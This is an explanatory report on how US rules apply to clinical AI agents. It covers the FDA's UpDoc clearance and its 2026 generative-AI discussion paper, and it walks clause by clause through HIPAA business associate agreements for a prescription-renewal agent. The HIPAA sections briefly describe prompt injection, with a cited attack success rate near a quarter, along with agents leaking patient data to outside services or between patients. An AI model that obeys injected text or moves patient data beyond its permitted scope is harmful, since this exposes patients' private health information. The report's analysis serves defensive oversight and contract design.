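| Who sets the treatment plan | A clinician | A clinician |
| How the patient enters data | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, chat, voice or connected device |
| How often the dose can rise | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
| How often the dose can fall | Daily | Daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review |
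| Use of symptoms | None | Can change the dose or lock the software |
| Clinical trial data in the application | None | None |
| Predetermined change control plan | No | Yes |

The FDA placed both products under a regulation that was written for calculators that predict lung function but also covers drug-dose calculators. Innolitics notes that this regulation lacks the detailed special controls that many newer ones have. The product type was well established before UpDoc applied. D-Nav had its own predicate, My Insulin Doser, and Amalgam Rx's *510(k) Summary* (2024) covers another dose calculator, iSage Rx, in the same category.

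UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and human factors studies, in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. It did no clinical testing for the application. The FDA based the clearance on these tests and the product's similarity to d-Nav, not on two trials of related products. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance's *DTx Product Profile* for d-Nav cites one of them, a randomised trial of automated insulin dosing published in *The Lancet* in 2019. Innolitics traces UpDoc to the other, a Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin that ended in 2022.

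### What the FDA's record leaves out

The FDA's public documents on UpDoc do not mention a language model. According to Innolitics, the trade press reported in 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several, including GPT-4. The company's summary describes voice and chat as a difference from d-Nav, but concludes that UpDoc raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The FDA's documents do not report how often the software records a spoken value wrongly.

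That error rate matters even though the dosing arithmetic is fixed. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 60 and the software records 160, a correct formula might raise the dose when the patient needs less insulin. Innolitics likewise considers the main risk to be that the language model fails to extract the right facts or pass them on, assuming that the dosing engine is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

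FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* provides good evidence for that assumption. UpDoc's change plan requires every modification to keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave core clinical decision-making unchanged. All automated tests must pass, and readings imported from a new source must exactly match manually entered values.

The plan is still fairly generous. It lets UpDoc change the default glucose range, raise the maximum dose that a clinician can configure, and add new insulins and languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. It also covers support for carbohydrate counting and for sliding scales, which set a dose from the current glucose reading. The company's summary describes this category more narrowly, as expanding workflow options "within the cleared dosing logic". The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change, but both it and the company's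 summary list only five, so "six" is probably a counting error.

Neither list includes replacing or updating a language model. Based on the public record, UpDoc would therefore have to judge such a change under the ordinary rule and apply again if it could significantly affect safety. A hospital buying the product should ask how the company makes that judgement and which model version it tested.

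### What the precedent permits

UpDoc's clearance shows that the FDA will clear patient-facing software that holds a conversation and changes a drug dose between visits, through a 510(k) and without a new clinical trial. The clinician authorises the plan in advance and need not approve every dose. This gives the software real autonomy, but d-Nav had the same autonomy six years earlier without a language model, so the new element is the conversation.

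The clearance does not cover a model that chooses the dose itself, selects a drug, diagnoses a disease or rewrites the treatment plan, nor does it cover drugs other than insulin. Another company could use UpDoc as a predicate only for a product with the same intended use, and the FDA could still ask for more evidence if the technology differed in a way that affected safety.

This limit matters to buyers because UpDoc markets something broader. McGuireWoods reports that the company describes an "agentic clinical AI platform" for deploying agents that work with the EHR and perform certain care tasks. Innolitics lists Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health as the first sites. A health system should check every function it plans to switch on against the indications in the clearance letter, since the clearance does not cover an agent on the same platform that manages blood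 pressure drugs.

The developer of the renewal agent could copy UpDoc's design by using a language model to talk to patients and fixed code to apply the renewal protocol. That would make the agent's decisions easier to test, but the agent also has to read free-text notes. A note might record that the patient stopped lisinopril because of a cough, and the fixed code could not use that fact unless the language model extracted it. UpDoc avoids much of this difficulty by asking patients for a short list of facts.

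### RecovryAI and breakthrough designation

The FDA has given a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI, a company whose generative AI software supports patients recovering from surgery. The FDA grants this designation before it decides whether a device can be marketed, so the designation does not authorize marketing. To qualify, a device must offer a more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet one of several criteria, such as using breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative.

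At this stage the FDA asks only for a reasonable expectation that the device could be more effective, since the full evidence usually doesn't exist yet. The company gets earlier and more frequent discussions with reviewers, and priority review when it submits its application. It still has to obtain clearance, De Novo classification or approval.

RecovryAI's designation suggests that the FDA is willing to work with a developer of patient-facing generative AI on what evidence to collect. It does not prove that the software is safe or effective, or that the company may sell it as a medical device. A hospital that sees the designation in a sales presentation should ask for the marketing authorisation number (UpDoc's is K253281), because a designation alone does not come with one.

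### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, and opened docket FDA-2026-N-7874 for replies until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it does not propose policy changes or communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A developer applying in December 2026 still has to meet the existing rules.

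#### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging the risk of a generative AI function on two axes. One is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is the activity the software performs, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels:

- non-directive information, such as a risk score for future heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department
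- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Innolitics reports examples from the paper that show how the axes combine. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient on adjusting long-acting insulin is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting a clot-dissolving order set for a stroke. An answer is no less directive if it adds "talk to your doctor."

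The FDA is also considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk, since patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. A conversation can begin with general information and, after several turns, shift to telling the patient what to do, so testing single questions would miss the change. An agent can also escalate too few cases or too many. One that sends every patient to the emergency department never misses an emergency, but it harms patients and overwhelms the hospital.

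The example agent falls in several places on this grid. The placements below are interpretations, and they matter to FDA review only for functions that are devices.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the chart for a clinician | Non-directive information | Usually limited, but higher if the summary omits a high potassium result |
| Proposing a renewal | Directive information or supervised action | Moderate, and severe for a patient with dangerous potassium |
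| Ordering a potassium test | Fully autonomous action | Usually limited, such as an unnecessary blood draw |
| Telling a patient to stop lisinopril | Directive information for a patient | Moderate to severe, depending on why the patient takes it |
| Renewing without review | Fully autonomous action | Moderate to severe |

The renewal proposal is hard to classify. The agent has provided information if the clinician reads its advice and writes the prescription, but it has arguably acted under supervision if it fills in the prescription and the clinician clicks once to send it. The risk to the patient is much the same either way, and the clinician may read less carefully when only a click is needed.

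Lenz compares the grid to the standard method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, activity represents probability, because less oversight makes harm from an error more likely. The substitution is rough, since a fixed rule that acts alone may make fewer mistakes than a model whose supervisor approves everything. The grid also leaves out volume. If 1% of the agent's 720 weekly proposals are wrong, clinicians have to catch about seven errors a week.

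According to Covington, the FDA leaves larger gaps by not explaining which functions are devices, how the grid relates to classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Without this information, a developer can describe its agent's risk but can't work out what to submit.

#### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA proposes a "competency-based" assessment for these devices, modeled partly on how medicine evaluates doctors. A developer cannot test every input to a system that accepts free text, just as exams do not cover every case a doctor might meet. The developer would first run benchmarks outside patient care and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA's paper requires testing "the final user-facing device", as configured for actual use, rather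 than the foundation model alone.

Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope when a user tries to push the software outside it, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers on repeated runs, and performing equally well across patient groups. One element, specific to agents, tests whether the agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool returns an error, and stops for a human before an irreversible action.

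Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in increasing order of rigour:

1. running the device on past patients' data
2. shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but staff do not see or use its outputs
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. clinicians' assessment of the device's work on real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The FDA writes that not every device would need a prospective study. It is also considering a role for independent third parties in testing. It suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a "median clinician in practice". An AI model could grade these answers if it met the same independence requirements as a human grader.

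Shadow deployment suits software that gives advice, but it is harder to use with agents because it leaves out the steps that most need testing. When the renewal agent finds an old potassium result, its next step is to order a new test and wait for the result. It can't place the order in a shadow run, so the developer has to end the case there or invent a result.

Sample size is another problem, and the FDA asks for help with it. If the agent handled 4,000 shadow requests without a dangerous error, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate was below about 0.075% (3 divided by 4,000). At 52,000 requests a year, that rate would allow up to 39 dangerous errors annually. Rarer errors would take far longer to rule out before marketing.

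#### Less certainty before marketing, more monitoring after

The FDA's most important question is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on the market if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians check samples of real outputs, and watching for changes in performance over time (drift). The agency also asks whether AI agents could do some of the supervising, and how developers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the work.

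Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one model version in one population, months before launch, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Developers pay the consultancy to help them through FDA review, and it emphasizes their savings, but it is right that a premarket study covers only one version. Sample size is another reason to support the exchange, because some errors are too rare to appear in any affordable study.

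The drawback is that patients are exposed to the errors that monitoring finds. The exchange is easier to defend for a renewal that a clinician can reverse the next morning than for a drug that can kill within an hour. It also depends on the monitor finding problems quickly and having the power to stop the device. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before, in guidance on benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Current quality rules require new verification when a developer changes a design, but a generative AI device may drift without a design change.

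The FDA is already trying a version of this in a pilot that exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive names one participant, Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. The pilot can show whether its participants collect useful data, but companies that did not volunteer for it may be less careful.

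#### Foundation models and agents

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's maker would give the agency confidential information about the model, and device developers could cite it in their applications without seeing it. Innolitics reports that the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each developer would still have to prove that its device works.

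A master file would address a real problem, since the developer is responsible for a component whose inner workings it may never see. But the maker of a general-purpose model has little reason to volunteer confidential training details for a small part of its business. The FDA acknowledges this weak incentive and asks what would make such a file useful. The commitment to announce updates would probably help developers most, and they can secure that by contract without a master file.

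The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether agents need additional evaluation or oversight because they act autonomously over several steps, use external tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Covington adds that the FDA expects some agents to fall outside device law. The agency has therefore recognised but not resolved the difficulties that the January decision-support guidance left open.

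### Replies to the FDA

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments in the docket, with widely differing advice. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation, close to what the FDA had already suggested. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to answer for the devices' safety and performance because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate the devices.

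The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises the most detailed objections. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, supports using the two axes to decide what evidence and monitoring a device needs. It opposes using a device's position on the grid to determine its class or route to market, which existing law already governs. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two developers could place similar products differently. This request is reasonable, since the renewal proposal fits two levels of activity equally well.

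The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries. If a small change in description brought a much heavier regulatory burden, developers would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. For example, a developer might add a confirmation click so that an "autonomous" agent counts as "supervised", without giving the clinician time to read anything. The Chamber proposes scaling premarket evidence and later monitoring gradually with risk.

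The Chamber rejects "competency" as an evaluation standard because the word implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatment options and recognising when to escalate. The FDA's ten elements include several of the same tasks, so the two approaches differ less than the wording suggests. Agents still need a test of the whole sequence, because errors carry over from one step to the next. The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests, and asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

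The Chamber opposes treating every patient-facing function as high risk. It distinguishes software that collects points to discuss at a future appointment from software that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the software staying in its role. The FDA's concern about conversations that gradually become directive applies to software that collects points for an appointment.

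The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance or changed its rules in response since October. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) described a policy as still planned. Covington warns that formal guidance could be months or years away, noting that the key guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. Until then, developers will learn the FDA's position mainly from individual decisions such as the one on UpDoc.

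### The comparison with Europe

European Union device law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must certify products in class IIa and above. A renewal proposal that a developer could sell in the United States under enforcement discretion would therefore need outside review in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats AI in such devices as high-risk and requires logging, risk management and human oversight. Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set a starting date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing until August 2028. Since August 2025, the Act has required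 makers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. The EU therefore requires some of the disclosure that the FDA's master file would leave voluntary.

Oscar Freyer, Jakob Kather and colleagues at TU Dresden argue in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article that US and European device law assumes static products with a narrow purpose, whereas agents adapt and can take on many tasks. Stricter review does not solve this problem. For the short term they suggest wider enforcement discretion, and for the long term a system closer to medical training, in which an agent earns more autonomy as it demonstrates safe performance. The FDA cites their article in its discussion paper. A predetermined change control plan partly addresses the concern about static products, since it lets a product change after clearance, but it does not help agents with a broad purpose,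 and UpDoc got through review by keeping its purpose narrow. The comparison with medical training is also imperfect. An examiner can reasonably expect a doctor who handles a case well to handle the same case well the next day, but even the best model that Liu and colleagues tested completed some tasks only on some attempts, so an exam for agents would have to repeat the same questions many times.

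## Writing the contract that gives an agent patient data

FDA clearance lets a developer sell an agent but does not give the agent the right to open a patient's chart. That right depends on HIPAA, which applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers as "covered entities" and to the identifiable health information they hold, called protected health information (PHI). Before an outside company handles PHI on a health system's behalf, the two must sign a business associate agreement (BAA). Chambers notes that using AI does not change which uses and disclosures HIPAA permits.

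### When a developer becomes a business associate

Under 45 CFR 160.103, a business associate is an outside person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on behalf of a covered entity, for work such as data analysis, quality assurance or practice management. The renewal agent's developer meets that definition once its servers receive the first chart, whether or not the parties have signed a BAA. If they haven't, the health system has broken the Privacy Rule by sharing the data, and the developer still owes the duties that HIPAA places directly on business associates.

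A developer can stay outside the definition if its software runs entirely on the health system's servers and the developer never has access to the data. Remote support usually brings the developer within the definition, because an engineer who logs in to investigate a fault will see charts.

The developer usually passes PHI on to other companies. When the renewal agent reads a potassium result, the developer's server typically puts the value into a prompt and sends it to the foundation model's provider, which may run the model on another company's cloud. Since 2013, HIPAA has treated subcontractors that handle PHI as business associates too, however far down the chain they are.

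| Link | Does it need a BAA? |
|---|---|
| Health system to developer | Yes |
| Developer to foundation model provider | Yes, between those two companies |
| Model provider to cloud host | Yes, between those two companies |
| Developer to a messaging platform that stores texts to patients | Yes |
| Messaging platform to a phone carrier that only transmits them | No, because the carrier is a mere conduit |
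| Health system to the laboratory that runs the potassium test | No, because the laboratory receives the data as a provider, for treatment |
| Health system to the maker of a model that runs on the hospital's own servers | No, if the maker receives no PHI |

Under 2016 HHS guidance, a cloud host that stores only encrypted PHI and has no decryption key is still a business associate.

The health system signs only the first of these contracts, so it normally has no contractual claim against the model provider. It should ask the developer for proof that the developer's BAA with the model provider covers the exact service the agent uses, since a provider may offer a BAA for one product but not another. If the health system builds its own agent and sends prompts straight to a model provider, it needs its own BAA with that provider.

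### What the contract must contain

Section 164.504(e) of the Privacy Rule sets the minimum. The BAA must state which uses and disclosures of PHI it allows, and the developer must agree to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the contract or the law allows, and safeguard it
- report any other use or disclosure it learns of, including breaches
- hold subcontractors to the same restrictions
- help the health system meet patients' rights to see their records, correct them and learn of certain disclosures
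- follow the Privacy Rule when it carries out one of the health system's own duties under it
- open its records on the use of PHI to HHS
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible

The contract must also let the health system terminate it if the developer violates a material term. For electronic PHI, section 164.314(a) requires the contract to commit the developer to comply with the Security Rule, bind its subcontractors to that rule and report security incidents.

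A health system can meet all of these legal requirements with a form written for a billing company, but that form would control an agent poorly.

### The renewal agent's contract, clause by clause

#### Permitted uses

BAAs commonly let the contractor use PHI as necessary to perform the services described in a separate agreement. That is narrow enough for billing software, because its code fixes what it reads. An agent chooses its own steps, so a service described as "processing renewal requests" could cover reading ten years of notes or typing a patient's symptoms into a public search engine.

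A better option is an annex that would list every read call and write call, the data each may access and its purpose, and forbid any others. The renewal agent's annex might be a dozen lines long, including permission to read kidney and potassium results and to order those two tests. The developer could add a tool only through a written amendment.

#### Training on PHI

Under the rules, a BAA may let the contractor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", and most forms include that phrase. Developers sometimes add "and to improve the services". This addition is valuable to an agent's developer because each correction a clinician makes to one of the 720 weekly proposals is a labelled example of a mistake.

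Using patient data to adjust a copy of the model that only this health system uses is fairly easy to defend as a service to the health system. Using the data to train the product that the developer sells to everyone is much harder to defend, because a BAA generally cannot permit a use that the Privacy Rule would forbid the health system itself. The developer can argue that training is part of its own administration, or that it improves the quality of the health system's care, but a buyer should not base a contract on either argument. A discount in return for the data makes the use even harder to defend, because HIPAA generally requires each patient's authorisation for a sale of PHI.

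The safer clause bars the developer and its subcontractors from using PHI to train, fine-tune or test any model except a named copy reserved for the health system. It should expressly cover clinicians' corrections and the agent's logs, because a developer may regard both as its own product data.

#### De-identification

Once PHI is properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies to it, and the health system loses control of the data unless the contract says otherwise. A developer may de-identify PHI for its own purposes only if the BAA permits it, and a typical clause does so "for any lawful purpose".

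HIPAA accepts two methods of de-identifying data. One removes 18 kinds of identifier, including every part of a date except the year. The other requires an expert to find that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first method would ruin the renewal agent's data, since nobody could tell whether a potassium result was 11 or 14 months old. A developer that wants useful data will therefore need the expert, who will have to account for free-text notes, where a sentence about a patient's job or family can reveal who the patient is.

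A health system with no reason to share the data can withhold permission. One that agrees to share it should require the expert method of de-identification, a copy of the expert's report, and a ban on re-identifying or reselling the data.

#### Subcontractors

The standard promise that subcontractors will accept the same restrictions assumes that the developer knows who they are. But an agent with a web search tool can send PHI to a company that neither party considered when they signed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents fail, lists the leak of personal data to an outside search service among its examples.

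The contract should name each subcontractor, including the model provider and the hosting provider, and give the health system 30 days to object to a replacement. The developer has to enforce this list with a technical control that blocks all network traffic from the agent except to the named companies.

#### Access to logs

HIPAA requires the developer to make its records available to HHS but doesn't give the health system a right to see them. Many contract templates copy that requirement without adding such a right. The right matters because the EHR's log will show that the agent read a note, but only the developer's log can show that the note's text then went to the model provider and into the agent's stored memory.

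Each time the agent accesses patient data, the developer should record the patient, the data accessed, the time, the renewal request that prompted the access, and everywhere the data was sent. The health system needs these records in a usable format, ordinarily within a few days and within hours during an investigation. The contract should also say how long the developer must keep them, because HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to required documentation and does not clearly cover raw logs. Records of the agent's clinical decisions need separate terms, which belong under monitoring.

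#### Return or deletion

The usual clause requires the developer to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends and to protect any PHI it cannot feasibly destroy. Syed and colleagues describe agent memory that accumulates sensitive data across sessions, so that an agent recalls one person's health details while working for another. This can happen years before the clause takes effect.

The contract should set separate time limits for keeping PHI in the agent's memory, its search indexes, the model provider's stored prompts and the backups. The renewal agent's working memory, for example, could expire when the agent closes a request. If the developer has trained a copy of the model on PHI, the contract should require it to delete that copy too, because models can reproduce private details from their training data. When the contract ends, the developer should give the health system the access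 logs before deleting anything, or the health system will lose the evidence it needs for a later investigation.

#### Notice of breaches

HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the covered entity, and some BAAs repeat that limit. An agent can cause a breach without an intruder, for instance by sending one patient's potassium result to another. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. At 1,000 requests a week, an addressing fault could affect 500 patients within days, and a breach of that size requires the health system to notify HHS at the same time as the patients instead of in an annual report.

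Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which they follow instructions contained in text they read, such as a patient's message or an outside document. Syed and colleagues report a test with 1,054 cases in which attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent running on GPT-4. That model is several generations old and the rate is out of date, but the researchers trace the problem to a basic weakness of language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text.

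HIPAA counts even an attempt at unauthorised access as a security incident. Business associate agreements often cover failed attempts with one standing notice that they happen constantly, which is sensible for routine firewall scans. The renewal agent's contract should exclude prompt injection attempts from that notice. It should also require a first report within 48 hours of a suspected breach, with the list of affected patients to follow.

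### Minimum necessary when the agent chooses what to read

Section 164.502(b) requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Hospitals mostly apply this by role. Section 164.514(d) requires them to identify which workforce members need access to which categories of information, so a billing clerk sees charges and an appointment clerk sees the schedule.

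An agent has a fixed purpose, but the data it needs can change as it works because each result shapes its next request. For example, nobody can say in advance which note will matter to a lisinopril renewal.

The standard does not apply when a health care provider requests PHI for treatment, or when someone discloses PHI to a provider for that purpose. A developer might argue that its agent shares this exemption because it makes requests on a doctor's behalf. The argument has some force when the agent fetches records from another hospital in the doctor's name, but it is weaker for the developer's own handling of the data, because a software company is not a provider. Chambers advises applying the standard to AI even though models "prefer large datasets".

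Giving the agent the whole chart is easy, but it is the hardest option to justify because section 164.514(d) allows use of an entire medical record only with a specific justification. A very short list of permitted data, however, can endanger patients. If the health system hides obstetric notes from the agent to protect privacy, the agent may propose renewing lisinopril for a pregnant patient, and the drug can seriously injure a fetus.

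Tiered access is a workable compromise. For every request, the renewal agent could read the drug list, allergies, pregnancy status, recent visits, and kidney and potassium results. It could open free-text notes from the past two years only after recording a reason. Psychotherapy notes, which HIPAA protects more strictly, would stay closed, and the agent would escalate if it appeared to need them. The EHR's permissions should enforce the tiers, because the model may ignore an instruction in its prompt or follow an injected one instead.

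The health system can then test whether the tiers are right. At 10,000 calls a week, a 1% sample gives the privacy office 100 calls to examine. The second tier is too loose if the agent keeps opening notes that have no bearing on its proposals, and too strict if clinicians keep rejecting proposals because of facts in notes the agent couldn't open. This record makes the agent easier to audit than a human reader, whose log entry may show only that someone opened the chart.

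### Telling the agent's activity from the clinician's

The quickest way to install an agent is often to let it work through a clinician's account. If the agent then opens 400 charts overnight, the EHR log attributes all of them to the clinician. If a patient complains that someone looked at her record without reason, the hospital cannot tell whether the clinician or the agent did it. The hospital also cannot revoke the agent's access without revoking the clinician's.

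The access standard in section 164.312 of the Security Rule requires systems to admit only "persons or software programs" that have access rights, so the rule has always provided for software with its own rights. Another provision requires a unique name or number to identify and track each user. The audit standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity, and the authentication standard requires a check that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be.

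The rule doesn't clearly require an agent to have its own identifier. It defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", and software is probably neither. A developer could argue that the doctor is the user and the agent is only the doctor's tool, like a keyboard. But unlike a keyboard, an agent chooses which charts to open. The audit standard also requires a way to examine activity, whatever "user" means, and a log that doesn't separate the agent's actions from the doctor's is of little use for that.

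A single service account for all of a vendor's software is an improvement but still doesn't show which agent acted or for whom. The renewal agent should have its own identity, and each log entry should record that identity, the software version, the responsible clinician and the renewal request. FHIR's audit format can record more than one participant in an event, so the obstacle is mainly configuration. Agents that operate the EHR through its screens are harder to tell apart from human users because they normally log in as one. The contract should forbid the developer from storing or using clinicians' passwords and should let the health system revoke the agent's access without the developer's involvement.

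Giving the agent a separate identity makes it manageable to examine 10,000 calls a week. Every chart the agent opens should match an open renewal request, and a simple program can flag any that does not.

### When the contractor is the health system's legal agent

HIPAA also uses the word "agent" in an older sense, from the federal common law of agency, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. Under section 160.402(c), a covered entity is liable for civil penalties when its legal agent violates HIPAA within the scope of the agency, and a business associate can be such an agent. Chambers puts the annual cap for the most serious category of violation at nearly $2.2 million.

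When HHS issued the current rule in January 2013, it explained how to tell whether a contractor is a health system's legal agent. The main factor is the health system's right to control how the contractor does the work, especially by giving instructions along the way. If the health system can only amend the contract or sue for breach, the contractor is probably not its agent. A clause that calls the developer an "independent contractor" does not settle the question, and a health system that has the right of control but never uses it may still be liable.

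A careful hospital wants to be able to tell the developer to pause the renewal agent, tighten a threshold or stop using a data source the same afternoon a problem appears. Each of these powers makes the developer look more like the hospital's legal agent. Giving them up would reduce the hospital's exposure to HIPAA penalties but make its patients less safe.

Whether the developer is the health system's legal agent also affects the deadline for notifying patients of a breach. Under section 164.404, the health system must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach, and it is treated as knowing what its legal agent knows. Suppose the developer discovers a breach on 1 March and reports it 45 days later, on 15 April. The health system must notify patients by 14 June at the latest if the developer is not its legal agent, but by 30 April if it is. The earlier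 deadline leaves the health system 15 days to investigate, identify the patients and write to them.

Patients can also wait longer to learn of a breach when nobody in the chain is a legal agent. A model provider may take up to 60 days to tell the developer, the developer another 60 to tell the health system, and the health system 60 more to tell patients. The total can reach 180 days, although each organization must also avoid unreasonable delay.

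The health system should keep the power to intervene, assume that the developer is its legal agent, and insist on the 48-hour report, which makes the earlier start of the breach-notification clock tolerable. The software is not a legal agent, because the common law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. But the clock also starts when the health system would have known of the breach through reasonable diligence, so an unread alert from the software in a hospital inbox could start it.

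### The rules in December 2026

HHS proposed a major overhaul of the Security Rule in January 2025 and has not finished it. The proposal would require encryption, multifactor authentication, revised BAAs, and written verification of business associates' safeguards every 12 months. It would also bring AI tools into the risk analyses that covered entities must already perform. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has reclassified the work as a "long-term action". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) stresses that the July 2027 date for final action is an estimate and that the existing rule applies until then. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026), takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part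 of the overhaul.

In the proposal's preamble, HHS treated PHI in AI training data and prediction models as protected when a covered entity or business associate maintains them for covered functions. It also expected risk analyses to cover which PHI an AI tool can access and who receives its output. The preamble to an unfinished rule is not binding, but it shows how HHS interprets existing duties.

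A health system can write the annual verification into its contract now, but the contract should name the standard and its version instead of copying the proposal's technical language. The EHR Association, the EHR makers' trade body, objects in a November post, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), that phrases such as "prevailing cryptographic standards" don't refer to a named standard.

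On 19 November 2026, HHS published a final rule changing the HIPAA Privacy Rule. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that covered entities then have 180 days to comply and that the deadline for giving patients their records falls from 30 days to 15. If the developer holds part of a patient's record, the BAA should require it to hand over that part within about five days.

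Older BAAs get extra time. According to *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline*, a checklist from the compliance directory HIPAA Path, a compliant BAA dating from before 19 November 2026 can stand until 18 January 2028 unless the parties renew or change it on or after 17 July 2027. The checklist also states that changes between January and July 2027 forfeit the extra time, which contradicts that rule. Anyone planning to add agent terms to an old BAA should check the dates in the Federal Register first. A BAA signed this month would get no extension under either version.

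The rulemaking would do little to ease the minimum necessary requirement. NCVHS (2026), the committee that advises HHS on health data, summarised the proposal as exempting disclosures to health plans for coordinating an individual's care. That exemption would not cover disclosures to a renewal agent's developer, which is not a health plan.

### What a BAA cannot control

A BAA does not satisfy state privacy law. Chambers describes proposed class actions against major California health systems over AI software that records consultations and drafts notes. The vendors had BAAs, but the plaintiffs allege that the software recorded patients without the consent that state law requires. A voice agent that takes renewal requests by phone could raise the same claim.

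The contract also does not govern whether the agent is right. Suppose the developer follows every clause, and the renewal agent, under its own identity, opens a note it is permitted to read. The note records that the patient's lips swelled on lisinopril, a reaction that can close the airway and rules out taking the drug again. The agent misreads this as harmless ankle swelling and proposes a renewal, a hurried clinician approves it, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Nobody used or disclosed PHI improperly, so there is no breach to report. The Security Rule's integrity standard was not violated either, because it protects records against improper alteration or destruction, and the note is unchanged.

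The access log would show that the agent opened the note but not how the agent interpreted it. The health system could not terminate under the business associate agreement, because the developer violated none of its terms. The service agreement has to give the health system a right to suspend or end the service for poor clinical performance, and it also has to include the terms on indemnity and insurance.

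## Giving an agent authority to act in a hospital

A person gets the authority to order a blood test for a hospital's patient from a state licence and then from the hospital. The rules for both assume a human applicant. Neither a data contract nor FDA clearance gives the renewal agent this authority.

### How a person gains authority

To license a doctor, state medical boards generally require a medical degree, passing scores on the national licensing exams and at least a year of supervised training. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants hold their own licenses, and many states also require them to have an agreement with a doctor.

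A licence does not authorise anyone to work in a particular hospital. Olszyk (2024), in *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO*, explains that states do not establish a doctor's competence to perform specific procedures in a specific facility. The hospital does that in five steps:

1. In credentialing, staff check the applicant's licence, training, work history and malpractice record with the organisations that hold the originals. They also search the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.
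2. The medical staff, the hospital's self-governing body of doctors and other practitioners, recommends privileges for specific clinical acts. A cardiologist might receive privileges to place stents but not pacemakers. The hospital's governing body, usually a board of directors, decides.
3. Colleagues watch or review the newcomer's first cases.
4. The hospital tracks every practitioner's results and reappraises each one at intervals. CMS (2008) recommends doing so at least every 24 months where state law sets no schedule.
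5. When a case goes badly, colleagues examine it in confidential peer review. The hospital can restrict or suspend privileges, immediately if patients are in danger, and the practitioner usually has a right to a hearing. If a suspension over competence or conduct lasts more than 30 days, the hospital must report it to the data bank, where other hospitals will find it.

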